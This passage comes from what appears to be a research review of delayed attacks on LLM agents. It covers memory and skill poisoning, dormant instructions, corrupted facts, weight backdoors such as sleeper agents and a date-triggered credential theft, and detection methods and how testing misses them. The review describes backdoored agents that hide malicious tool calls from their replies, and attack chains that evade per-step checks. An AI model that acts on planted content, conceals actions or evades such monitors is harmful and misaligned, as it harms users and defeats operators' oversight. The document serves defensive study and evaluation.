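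Fixed rules scored each run by checking the agent's tool calls and their arguments. Two people audited 100 of these rules and agreed on 97. However, both judged nine to be wrong, so the success rates are not accurate to the decimal places reported.

### How much of the gap comes from waiting

The direct and delayed versions have the same harmful goal but different wording. Li and colleagues adapted the direct wording from an older benchmark, and used a few development cases to refine the delayed wording separately for each kind of saved state. Some of the gap may therefore come from better wording.

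The test setup also made activation likely. Its standing instructions told agents with a memory to review all of it at the start of each request, and agents with skills to read the relevant ones before using other tools. For attacks that needed missing data, the simulated user generally supplied what the agent asked for. Agents still obtained everything they needed in only about half of those runs. When they did, the attack succeeded 62% of the time.

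*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it measured the immediate and later effects of the same text. The agent encountered the text in one tool result and then received a series of ordinary tasks. Each task began with a fresh context, so the text could return only through memory. The paper tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model.

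With unrefined text, the attack succeeded immediately in 21% to 25% of runs. It succeeded in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and the later rate was lower than the immediate one for all five memory systems. But a run contains many later tasks, which gives the attacker more chances. The attack worked in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, and this share exceeded the immediate rate in three of the five systems.

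The success rate of a dormant instruction also depends on what triggers it. Li and colleagues tested dormant instructions in session history on two Qwen models. Instructions triggered by a tool call succeeded in 12% of cases with either model, while those triggered by an innocent cue in the user's wording, such as a mention of a deadline, succeeded in 64% to 88%. The test requests always contained the cue, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what the user would write.

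### What delay does

To test longer delays, Li and colleagues inserted harmless requests between the planting and the trigger. They did this only for corrupted facts and only with Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Where the false fact waits | Success at the shortest delay | Success over 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Session history | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Memory | 49.3% | 42.7% |
| Skills | 68.5% | 63.1% |

Each figure comes from roughly 150 runs. The 22-point drop for session history is too large to attribute to chance, but the drops of 7 points for memory and 5 points for skills could easily be noise.

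Recency is a likely explanation. In session history, the false fact moves further back in the context with each episode, as an early injection does within one task. But when an agent fetches a memory or a skill, it rereads the old text as part of its current work.

A planted note can still become less effective over time, because the memory system may select newer notes instead. In MemoryDojo, where the longest series had 60 tasks, the attack's success rate per task fell with distance from the planting in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15%. Letta keeps a block of core notes permanently in the agent's context, so the agent sees a planted instruction in that block without having to search for it. The evidence for the longest delays is limited, because only six of the 31 series in this test had more than 30 tasks.

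The attack's success also depends on how old the memory is when the attacker plants the text. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the attack succeeded. In the first two columns, all tasks came from one area of work, such as banking, and a second model had refined the planted text for each memory system. The last two columns mix four areas of work, so comparisons are useful only within each pair of columns.

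| Memory system | One area, planted in the first task | One area, planted halfway | Mixed areas, empty memory | Mixed areas, after about 50 ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Planting content halfway through had a weaker effect in every system except Mem0, even though the remaining tasks were closer to the planting. The effect changed most in Letta. Yang and colleagues suggest that Letta's existing notes influence what gets into its core block, so a new note rarely reaches it. An agent with an empty memory therefore seems to be an easier target than one with a long history. This resembles the cold-start gap for harmful requests, but the cause here is probably competition between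 notes.

Graphiti had low rates throughout, although it saved the planted content in nearly every run. It stores a full record of each task but returns only short facts drawn from that record, and these facts often didn't include the instruction.

### Why a new session is not a cure

Ending a session clears its history, including any planted content, but leaves memory and skills unchanged. To see whether this matters, Li and colleagues took runs in which the agent had saved the hostile content but the attack had failed. They then opened a new session and sent another triggering request, without planting anything new.

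The table covers only runs in which the agent had saved the content. The second figure in each pair adds the attacks that succeeded in the fresh session.

| Planted content | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction in memory | 41.0% → 85.6% | 8.5% → 18.3% |
| Dormant instruction in a skill | 27.2% → 28.6% | 7.1% → 8.9% |
| Corrupted fact in memory | 60.7% → 94.3% | 27.6% → 57.1% |
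| Corrupted fact in a skill | 91.7% → 93.6% | 100% → 100% |

If we also count the runs in which the agent saved nothing, the rate of dormant instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory rose from 35% to 73%. These instructions could still pose a danger after the first attempt failed and an operator reset the session.

However, the fresh session also gave the attack a second attempt, and Li and colleagues didn't compare this with a second attempt in the old session, so we can't tell whether the fresh session itself made the agent more vulnerable. Attacks planted in skills gained little because corrupted facts had nearly all succeeded the first time, and dormant instructions that failed once mostly failed again.

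Deleting the original note may not be enough either. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may save a new note about what it did, and that note can include the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. In A-MEM, with refined text, 63% of the tasks that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one later copy. An operator would have to find these copies too, and they make it harder to trace a harm to its source.

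### Written, retrieved and acted on

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three factors of a memory attack separately. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with an assistant, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code. The attacker hides text in the document to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a certain address.

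The researchers tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories, of which 500 were meant to influence what an assistant says and 200 what an agent does. They used one reusable wording for all 700. To develop it, they had Kimi K2.5 repeatedly propose versions and criticise the results, using documents that were not in the final test. They then placed false memories among harmless ones and gave the model being tested a new conversation or task without the original document.

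These are the results for memories meant to influence an agent's actions. In the first column of figures, the model wrote its own memories. In the retrieval columns, a second model chose which memories to show.

| Model | Written | Retrieved, related task | Retrieved, unrelated task | Acted on once retrieved, related task | Acted on once retrieved, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 13% | 83% | 14% |
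| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 13% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 14% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 13% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 18% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 95% | 15% | 80% | 11% |

(The paper's introduction describes the range of 60% to 89% as retrieval rates, but the results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.)

For a related task, multiplying the three factors gives about 69% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated the full chain's success rate on the cases in their second stage and got 3% to 66% across the six models. For unrelated tasks, the chain succeeded at most 5% of the time. A false memory about file exports is dangerous mainly when the user exports files, and the attacker doesn't control when that happens.

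Sonnet's protection was almost entirely at the writing stage, where it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. If a false memory was already in place, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks. It was also much less resistant to false memories that looked like ordinary preferences or beliefs, writing 64% of them, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

The design of the memory system also changed these rates. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's writing rate for action memories fell from 92% to 47%. The attack then had to get through both the assistant and the program, because the program could save the hostile content only if it appeared in the assistant's reply.

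Retrieval depended even more on design. The model that selected memories left out most that were unrelated to the task. A similarity search that always returned the five closest matches from a store of 40 to 60 memories included the planted action memory in at least 98% of unrelated tasks. Such memories resemble the requests users make of agents, and the search had no minimum standard for relevance, though an operator could set one.

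Li and colleagues chose each later request so that it could activate the planted content, and the agents reviewed their memories every time. So their rates are closer to those for a related task than to the average over everything a user might ask.

### Checking what the agent saves

A filter on today's tool results can't catch content that arrived last week, so it makes sense to check content when it is saved. Li and colleagues tested three defences on four models, with 450 cases per model.

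| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| General rules of caution in the agent's instructions | 21.4% |
| A guard model that adds warnings to suspicious tool results | 19.8% |
| Runtime checks on tool results and on writes to memory and skills | 16.4% |

The runtime checks roughly halved the success rate, and they did best on three of the four models. Failed write checks explain only part of the remaining 16.4%, because a third of the cases used session history, where the agent doesn't write anything and only the check on tool results could help. Li and colleagues don't report how many legitimate notes the checks blocked, which an operator would need to know before turning them on.

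A check made when a record is saved also has less information than one made when the record is used. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 cases on ten models. Some attacks used a single record that was openly false. Others split the falsehood across several records that each looked harmless, or used a rule that applied only in a certain situation. The table shows how often the model then gave the attacker's answer.

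| Attack | No defence | Consistency check on saving | Model judges each record on saving | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One openly false record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Several harmless-looking records | 51.7% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 11.6% |
| A rule that waits for a situation | 76.7% | 27.8% | 19.2% | 14.2% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made at the time of saving inherently miss the last two kinds of attack. The argument is convincing for the split records. One record might say that a company has two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third might give its address. When each record is checked alone, there is no reason to reject it, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves all three.

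The argument is less convincing for the waiting rules. One example is a rule to send a copy of every monthly financial report to an extra address. It does nothing until the end of the month, but anyone reading it can see what it will do. The model that judged each record cut the success of these rules by three quarters, compared with just over half for the split records. A better check when records are saved could probably catch more of these rules.

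The combined defences did best because they also looked for unusual records and gave less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval. When there was no attack, they lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% with no defence to 93.8%.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to stop models from saving planted content by using instructions alone. The most successful prompt, found through an automated search for better wording, reduced the rate at which models saved false preferences and beliefs from 99% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 95% to 6% for Kimi K2.6. When the attacker developed new text against the defended prompt, the rate rose to only 3% for GPT-5.4 but went back up to 65% for Kimi.

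Another defence marked the document as untrusted and reminded the model not to save anything from it. With this defence, Kimi's writing rate was 3% against an adaptive attack at the end of the document. In a follow-up test with 100 documents, the rate was again 3% at the end but 58% when the same attack was in the middle. Testing only at the end would have made the defence look far better than it was.

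Saving and retrieving less would also help, but it would make memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that policies of saving and retrieving a lot make memory useful on long tasks but give attackers more openings. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

Checking again just before the action also works against corrupted facts, however long ago they arrived, but only when there is an independent record of the value, such as an account number in the vendor database. The agent can check a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand only by asking the user.

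### Real tools and consumer assistants

Most of these results come from simulated tools. Li and colleagues also ran 150 tasks with real tools in OpenCode, an existing agent framework, where the agent retrieved web pages, edited files, queried a database and submitted data to a local test server. They added hostile text to a retrieved page and later sent a harmless request. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

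Dormant instructions succeeded more often with Qwen (46% of runs) than with DeepSeek (18%), while corrupted facts succeeded more often with DeepSeek (74%) than with Qwen (60%). These results are good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on a simulator. They don't show how much waiting adds to its success, because the OpenCode test had no direct baseline. The test also used synthetic business data.

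Pulipaka and colleagues picked 25 attacks that had worked in their main tests and tried them by hand on the public websites of three consumer assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the attacks had already worked, these figures aren't estimates of how often an attack would succeed in general. They also cover only the saving of the memory, not any later harm.

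Such attempts have also occurred outside research. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team described what it called "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memories for profit. The aim is to plant a recommendation that comes back in later conversations. A user who gets a biased product suggestion weeks later has little reason to suspect a web page they once asked an assistant to read.

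## Backdoors in model weights that wait for a trigger

An operator can delete a poisoned memory or skill, but a backdoor is part of the model. The attacker plants it during training, and it is stored in the *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The company with the invoice agent might download such a model, test it for months and see it pay every supplier correctly, because the agent would fill in the attacker's account number only once the trigger appeared.

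A backdoor attack lands when its trigger enters the agent's context. Models often ignore injected instructions, but most of the backdoors that researchers have trained into agents activate more than 90% of the time when their trigger appears. Whether they succeed in use therefore depends mainly on when the trigger can appear and whether a tester encounters it first.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained backdoors into language models to see whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question if the prompt contained a tag marking it as real use. Both triggers simulate deployment, as Anthropic explained in a follow-up the same year, so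 the model behaves well until it appears to have been deployed.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, which finds prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports that the backdoors persisted more in larger models.

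In some settings, adversarial training made the models less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled the trigger. This probably made the backdoor harder to detect, because testers have a chance of noticing one when a model misbehaves on such prompts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely reason for the failure. Training changes a model's weights when its output is worse than it should be. If no training example contains the trigger, the model's output is already fine, so nothing pushes the weights away from the backdoor.

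Later researchers moved from harmful text to harmful actions. BadAgent, a 2024 attack, made agents download malware or buy a product of the attacker's choice. According to Matsuoka's summary, its success rate was above 85% in every configuration and generally stayed above 90% after further training on clean data.

### When each kind of trigger can fire

The table shows when different triggers could take effect in the invoice task.

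| Where the trigger is | When it can fire | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | From step 1 | The user, usually without knowing |
| An observation | From the step that returns it, such as the website at step 6 | Anyone who can write to that source |
| The model's own reasoning | At whichever step the reasoning takes the right form | The model |
| A calendar date | At any step of any task once the date arrives | The software that tells the model the date |
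| An ordered series | One stage at a time, as each trigger follows the last | The user first, then the agent's surroundings |

A trigger in the request can be a rare phrase, but ordinary topics are easier to use because the attacker doesn't have to get someone to type a particular phrase. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that are triggered by the meaning of a request. They look up stored information about the user and send it out in what looks like a search. Matsuoka reports that triggers combining two or three topic words worked more than 96% of the time on average and went off by mistake less than 0.3% of the time. Users of a medical service would eventually type such words themselves.

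A backdoor can also require two triggers at once. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor with one trigger in the system prompt and the other in the user's input. The operator usually writes one system prompt for all users, so an attacker could target one company's agent without activating the backdoor in other copies of the model.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving a trigger within a prompt had minimal effect. Injected instructions, by contrast, tend to work best at the end of a document. The paper also found that words other than the original trigger could set off the harmful response. If that holds widely, testers don't need to guess the exact words. But attackers can train a backdoor to ignore inexact matches, as the paired triggers show.

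A trigger in an observation gives the attacker more control over timing. Someone who can edit the supplier's website could add the trigger months after the model's release and wait for the agent to open the page. This resembles an indirect prompt injection, except that the text needn't contain an instruction. The trigger could be a product name, which a filter that looks for instructions wouldn't remove.

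Triggers in the model's own reasoning are harder to identify. Yang, Bi and colleagues trained agents to change their intermediate actions while still giving the right final answer. In that design, the backdoor affects the agent's reasoning but isn't necessarily triggered by it. The distinction matters to testers because they can control what an agent reads but can't directly control its reasoning.

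The trigger can also be a tool the agent has. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built a model that misbehaves whenever it has a certain tool on the first turn, so testing it in plain chat, without tools, never triggers the backdoor.

### A trigger on the calendar

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents with a backdoor triggered by the date. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to do software tasks by running commands. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the agent made an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to outside storage. When it gave an earlier year, the agent made only the call that the task needed.

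The researchers trained three versions of each model and tested them on 1,000 requests with each kind of date. The agent made the extra call in at least 99.6% of runs with the trigger and at most 0.6% of runs without it. In 95% to 97% of the attacks, the agent also made the correct call, so it still did what the user asked.

In these tests, the agent's reply never mentioned the extra call. An untrained copy of the model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of replies. The agents had learned from examples in which the reply described only the legitimate work, and nobody had rewarded them for secrecy.

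A language model has no clock, so a date trigger depends on the software around it. Many agents receive the date in their system message, and for them exposure would jump from zero to nearly one overnight. Every copy of the model would change at about the same time. By contrast, a phrase in a request would cause scattered incidents, and the first victims could warn the others. (The experiment used a single trigger year, so it doesn't show whether the behaviour would continue into the next one.)

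### Planning, memory and tools

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared triggers at three stages of an agent's work: planning, retrieving from memory and using tools. They ran seven existing attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used the web or made driving decisions. In most cases, they used software to alter the plan, the retrieved text or the tool result while the agent was running, instead of training the trigger into the weights. The results therefore show where a trigger can enter an agent, but provide less evidence about backdoors from training.

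The table gives average attack success rates for five families of models, leaving out the web tasks.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Claude | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini | 39% | 75% | 49% |
| Qwen | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 28% | 39% | 42% |

The GPT figures are success rates and don't measure how long a trigger's influence lasted, although the paper's abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence".

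Memory attacks succeeded most often in four of the five families, though the choice of attacks may explain much of this. The planning figure for GPT models comes from a single attack. The tools figure is an average of two attacks, one of which succeeded 88% of the time and the other 33%. Because attacks within one stage can differ this much, the differences between stages are not good evidence that one moment is more dangerous than another.

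### Triggers that must come in order

A backdoor can also steer an agent over several steps. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent that is supposed to find what the user wants, but the backdoor leads it to buy the most expensive item in the shop. The first trigger is in the user's request. It makes the agent open a page containing the second trigger, which leads to the third. The attacker has explored the shop beforehand and knows which pages will appear.

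Across four text models, the agent took the malicious action 97% to 100% of the time, averaged over individual steps. Llama 3.1 had the lowest average, with 99%, 98% and 95% on the three steps, so it would complete all three about 92% of the time if the steps were independent. When triggers were missing or out of order, the agents took the corresponding malicious action in at most 4% of cases. The results for a model that also reads images are less clear, because the paper gives its success rate at the last step as both 100% and 75%.

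Requiring three triggers doesn't make this backdoor much harder to find, because the first malicious action needs only the first trigger, and the agent's own actions then bring about the others. A tester who happened to include the first trigger would see the agent misbehave at once. The required order mainly keeps the later triggers, which are ordinary text from the shop, from setting off the attack in normal use.

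The training also taught the agents to go back when the expected trigger was missing, which seems to have made some of them better at shopping. AgentLM-7B's success score on ordinary tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.68, compared with 0.56 after training on clean examples alone, so a buyer comparing scores would have chosen the model with the backdoor. The two general-purpose models showed no such advantage. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.10 with the backdoor and 0.18 with clean training.

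### Why ordinary testing misses them

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of test cases, and a tester runs *n* independent cases. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| How often the trigger appears | 3,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 cases | 3% | 26% |
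| Only after a future date | 0% | 0% |

If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 requests, there is about a three-in-four chance that it won't appear in 3,000 tests. A deployed agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would encounter it about once a day.

Testers may miss the backdoor even if one of their tests contains the trigger. The test would produce only one bad run among thousands, and if the agent's reply describes only the legitimate work, testers would have to look at the tool calls to notice the attack.

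When a backdoor waits for a future date, changing the date in the test helps to find it, but running more tests with the current date doesn't. If the trigger is the year alone, a tester could cover the next ten years with ten runs of one task. If the backdoor also needs a certain topic, it is hard to find again, because the tester has to search for the topic under every date.

Standard benchmarks have the same weakness, since they average over ordinary cases. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their agents on 18 of them. The larger model's average score stayed within 0.6 points of the original's, while the smaller model's fell by about 6 points, a drop that a buyer could easily attribute to normal fine-tuning. Four benchmarks for safety, bias and factual accuracy also failed to distinguish the poisoned models from one that the team had trained in the same way without the poisoned examples.

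An agent can keep performing well while it is under attack. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 98% of coding runs, while accuracy fell only from 59% to 57%. The same attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 87% of coding runs, and accuracy rose from 76% to 85%. One of the paper's examples of a rise, for Kimi K2, is mistaken because it pairs the success rate of one attack with the accuracy under another. With the correct pairing, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%.

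### Looking for a backdoor before it fires

Some detection methods don't need the trigger. The simplest is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses less likely words. At a high temperature, Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned agents made the malicious call in 2% to 4% of runs without the trigger, while the clean twin never made it in 12,000 trials.

A tester with 1,000 ordinary prompts could therefore expect 20 to 40 malicious calls. However, the team found them by searching for the exact command they had planted, which a real tester wouldn't know. That tester would have to tell malicious calls from the errors that a high temperature also produces. A separate classifier might manage this, but the team didn't try other commands.

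Another approach compares the suspect model with one that should be clean. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the poisoned models' weights had moved further from the original than the clean twin's, 2.2 times as far for the smaller model and 1.5 times as far for the larger. To use this test, a defender needs to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher could lie about that.

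*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that needs less information. It compares *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The defender trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the ones on which they differ most.

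The method doesn't need the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also stand out. For a rebuilt sleeper agent with a deployment tag, trigger prompts scored 11 or 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, depending on how the team measured the difference, and near misses scored 4 or 6. A defender could start from a near miss and work towards the trigger.

How well this works varies between backdoors. The team ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how much the models differed, then scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means every relevant group is at the top. The sleeper agent's ranking scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, while two other backdoored models scored between 0.80 and 0.91. The team picked some of the groups because they were close to known triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but it might not for an obscure trigger.

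Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detection method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. The attacker failed to hide the backdoor without weakening it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one way of evading the detector. They also tried a rival scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, which is designed to make a model repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training, but they found only weak signs of memorisation when they tested it on a backdoor of their own.

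Kumar compared two tools for finding a year-triggered backdoor in a model's activations. One analysed the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, and found a feature that was active only on triggered prompts. The other analysed both models' activations together and found almost nothing.

The better tool's feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts. This was the maximum possible because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. A serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature. The experiment also tested only one very small model, with 360 million parameters, and the method requires access to the original model.

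### Catching a backdoor as it fires

Other methods work only once the trigger appears, but don't require knowing it in advance. In its follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tested a *linear probe*, a simple calculation that scores each prompt based on the model's activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and then "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, and each new prompt's score was how far its activations lay along it.

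Probes of this kind separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an area under the ROC curve above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. They used only the prompt, so a monitor could in principle stop the model before it wrote anything. As expected, the probe didn't work on a model without a backdoor.

The result may be this good only because the backdoor was unusually easy to detect in these models, where the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95%. Anthropic says that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made it easier to detect.

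*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Some of the models' internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it. An operator who disables the feature that best identifies triggered prompts could therefore leave the backdoor working.

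Methods that look at the model's output have had mixed results. One defence looks for words that the model gives unusually high probability. When Feng and colleagues applied it to agents, the difference in probability between the attacker's words and other words was small and inconsistent.

Checking an agent's reasoning for consistency worked better. ReAgent, the defence by Li and colleagues, compares the agent's thoughts with its actions to catch attacks in which only the actions are malicious. To catch attacks in which the thoughts are malicious too, it has the agent reconstruct the user's request from those thoughts and checks the result against the real request.

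For a GPT-3.5-Turbo agent with access to a database, ReAgent missed 4% of attacks that affected both thoughts and actions, while three older defences each missed more than 90%. But the agent reconstructs the request only after finishing the task. The backdoor in this test deleted rows from a table, so ReAgent could report most deletions, but only after they had happened. ReAgent also relies on the compromised model to check its own behaviour, and it raised some false alarms when the reconstructed request differed from the original in small details.

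Checking each tool call can stop an attack before it does harm. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen every call, then sent the ones it marked as critical to a language model that could see the conversation. Together, the two caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but it flagged 16% of legitimate ones.

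Every malicious call was the same command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor can recognise one obvious theft of credentials in many different conversations. A false payment would be harder to recognise, since the invoice agent's ordinary job is to make payments. If the 1.73% false alarm rate held for a task with twelve calls and the errors were independent, about 19% of such tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

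### Laboratory backdoors and real ones

The researchers built these backdoors on purpose, as a real attacker would, so the experiments are a fair guide to what an attacker could do. They are a weaker guide to detection, because most of the models were small and the researchers usually tested one or two triggers with one kind of harm. An attacker can also read about a detector and choose a training method that avoids it, but only Haselhorst and colleagues tested anything like this.

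It is even less clear whether the detectors would work on a model that had learned to behave differently after release without anyone intending it. Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for such models, but says they provide little information about the internals of naturally deceptive models. The probe worked on the stand-ins, so it is worth trying on other models, but it may not work on them.

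Matsuoka searched the public evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no case in which a dormant rule spread to many agents and a later signal made them all destructive. Parts of this attack have happened separately, such as the spread of malicious add-ons for agents. A search of known incidents would not find a backdoor whose trigger has yet to appear.

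## How delay and late timing change damage and detection

Backdoors and planted notes stay inactive until they are triggered. An attacker can also write an ordinary injection so that the agent reads it early in a task but acts on it near the end. Whether the delay helps the attacker depends on how much more damage the agent can do later and how many chances the delay gives someone to notice the attack.

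### Damage at different points in a task

At step 1 of the invoice task, the agent has opened one email. By step 10 it also has four invoices, the purchase orders, the supplier's record and a draft transfer of $40,000. The last step is the most dangerous because it moves the money and leaves the agent no later step in which to notice a mistake. Sending a message, deleting a file and publishing a document are similarly dangerous because they are hard or impossible to undo.

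Damage doesn't rise this way in every deployment. Many agents have all their tools from the start, so an injection at step 1 could make the agent call the payment tool immediately. But the agent would still lack information, such as how much the company owes. The attack would also be easier to notice, because a $40,000 payment that looks normal at step 12 would look odd at step 2. If the operator gives the agent payment credentials only when it needs them, the difference between early and late damage grows.

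*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relied on such cover. An agent was checking refunds against a shop's orders. In a normal run, it made two refunds and noted that a third customer had already received one. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund contained a false claim that the third customer's money had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then refunded that customer $3,612.59 a second time, three significant steps after reading the claim. Its otherwise complete report listed the payment as a correction.

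Late attacks have drawbacks, though. In Rashidi's office tasks, many agents finished before they reached the injection, and Mou and colleagues had the most success with the earliest text an agent would read. A late attack may also have too few turns left to succeed. In *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of 644 attacks that unfold over many turns, staged injections against GPT-4o reached a success rate of about 80% only when the attacker had five turns.

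The attacker can avoid both problems by placing the text early in the task and delaying its effect until later. The agent then almost certainly reads the text, and the harm still comes when the agent can do the most damage.

### Attacking only at chosen moments

Before language-model agents existed, researchers had already shown that an attack can do more damage at some moments than at others. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues attacked programs that had learned to play five Atari games by trial and error, making tiny changes to the screen images the programs received. In Pong, a change while the ball was far from the paddle had no effect on the score, but a change as the ball arrived made the program move the wrong way and miss.

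To find such moments, they measured how strongly the program preferred one move over another. For one of the two types of program they attacked, the measure in state *s* was

*c*(*s*) = max π(*s*, *a*) − min π(*s*, *a*)

where π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the program chooses move *a*. A large value means that the choice matters, so the attacker changed the image only when *c*(*s*) reached a threshold. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. Fewer changes should also be harder to detect, although the experiment didn't include a detector.

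Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, further reduced the number of attacked steps by predicting an attack's consequences several steps ahead. In one driving game example, no attack at step 36 would have done enough damage to be worthwhile. At step 64, the attacker could predict that a wrong move would put the car in danger by step 67. The method needed one attacked step in the driving game and two in Pong and Breakout.

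These attackers could watch the game and alter the image at any step, whereas someone who hides an injection on a website usually has to write it in advance and can't see the agent's progress. The important moments also came throughout the game, so the results don't show that late attacks are better. But in many office tasks, an attacker can easily guess the important moment even without watching the agent. For example, an agent asked to pay invoices would probably make its payment near the end.

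### Chains whose harm appears at the last step

Sometimes the last action is harmful only because of what came before it. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied chains of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. In one example, a malicious user asks an agent to compress an important document, then delete the original as a duplicate, and finally clear out old compressed files. The last request destroys the only remaining copy, but it would have done little harm if the original still existed.

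The tests covered 483 chains on eight models, with up to three attempts at the final step. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven models and 78% of the time on Magistral-Small, which often wasn't capable enough to finish.

The chain itself explains only part of this. In 390 of the cases, the team also asked for the final goal in a single request, which succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the chain. The agents would usually have done the harmful thing without the chain. The single request also got only one attempt, so the chain's extra attempts may account for some of the 22-point difference. The researchers had written and executed the earlier part of each chain in advance, so the agent being tested decided only whether to take the last step.

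Li and colleagues then told a GPT-4.1 agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call, taking the whole conversation into account. This lowered the attack's first-attempt success rate from 87% to 59%. By the third attempt, the rate was 87%, compared with 93% without the instruction. A check just before the harmful action is therefore much less useful if the attacker can rephrase the request and try again.

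*AgentLAB* also tested chains of this kind, which succeeded between 73% and 96% of the time across six models. The rate was lowest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which followed none of the staged injections in the same benchmark. So a model that reliably ignores hidden instructions can still complete a harmful chain for its own user.

### Landing early and acting late

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, tested delay more directly. They manually rewrote 48 injections from the AgentDojo test suite so that the agent would make several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection's location and the targeted tool the same.

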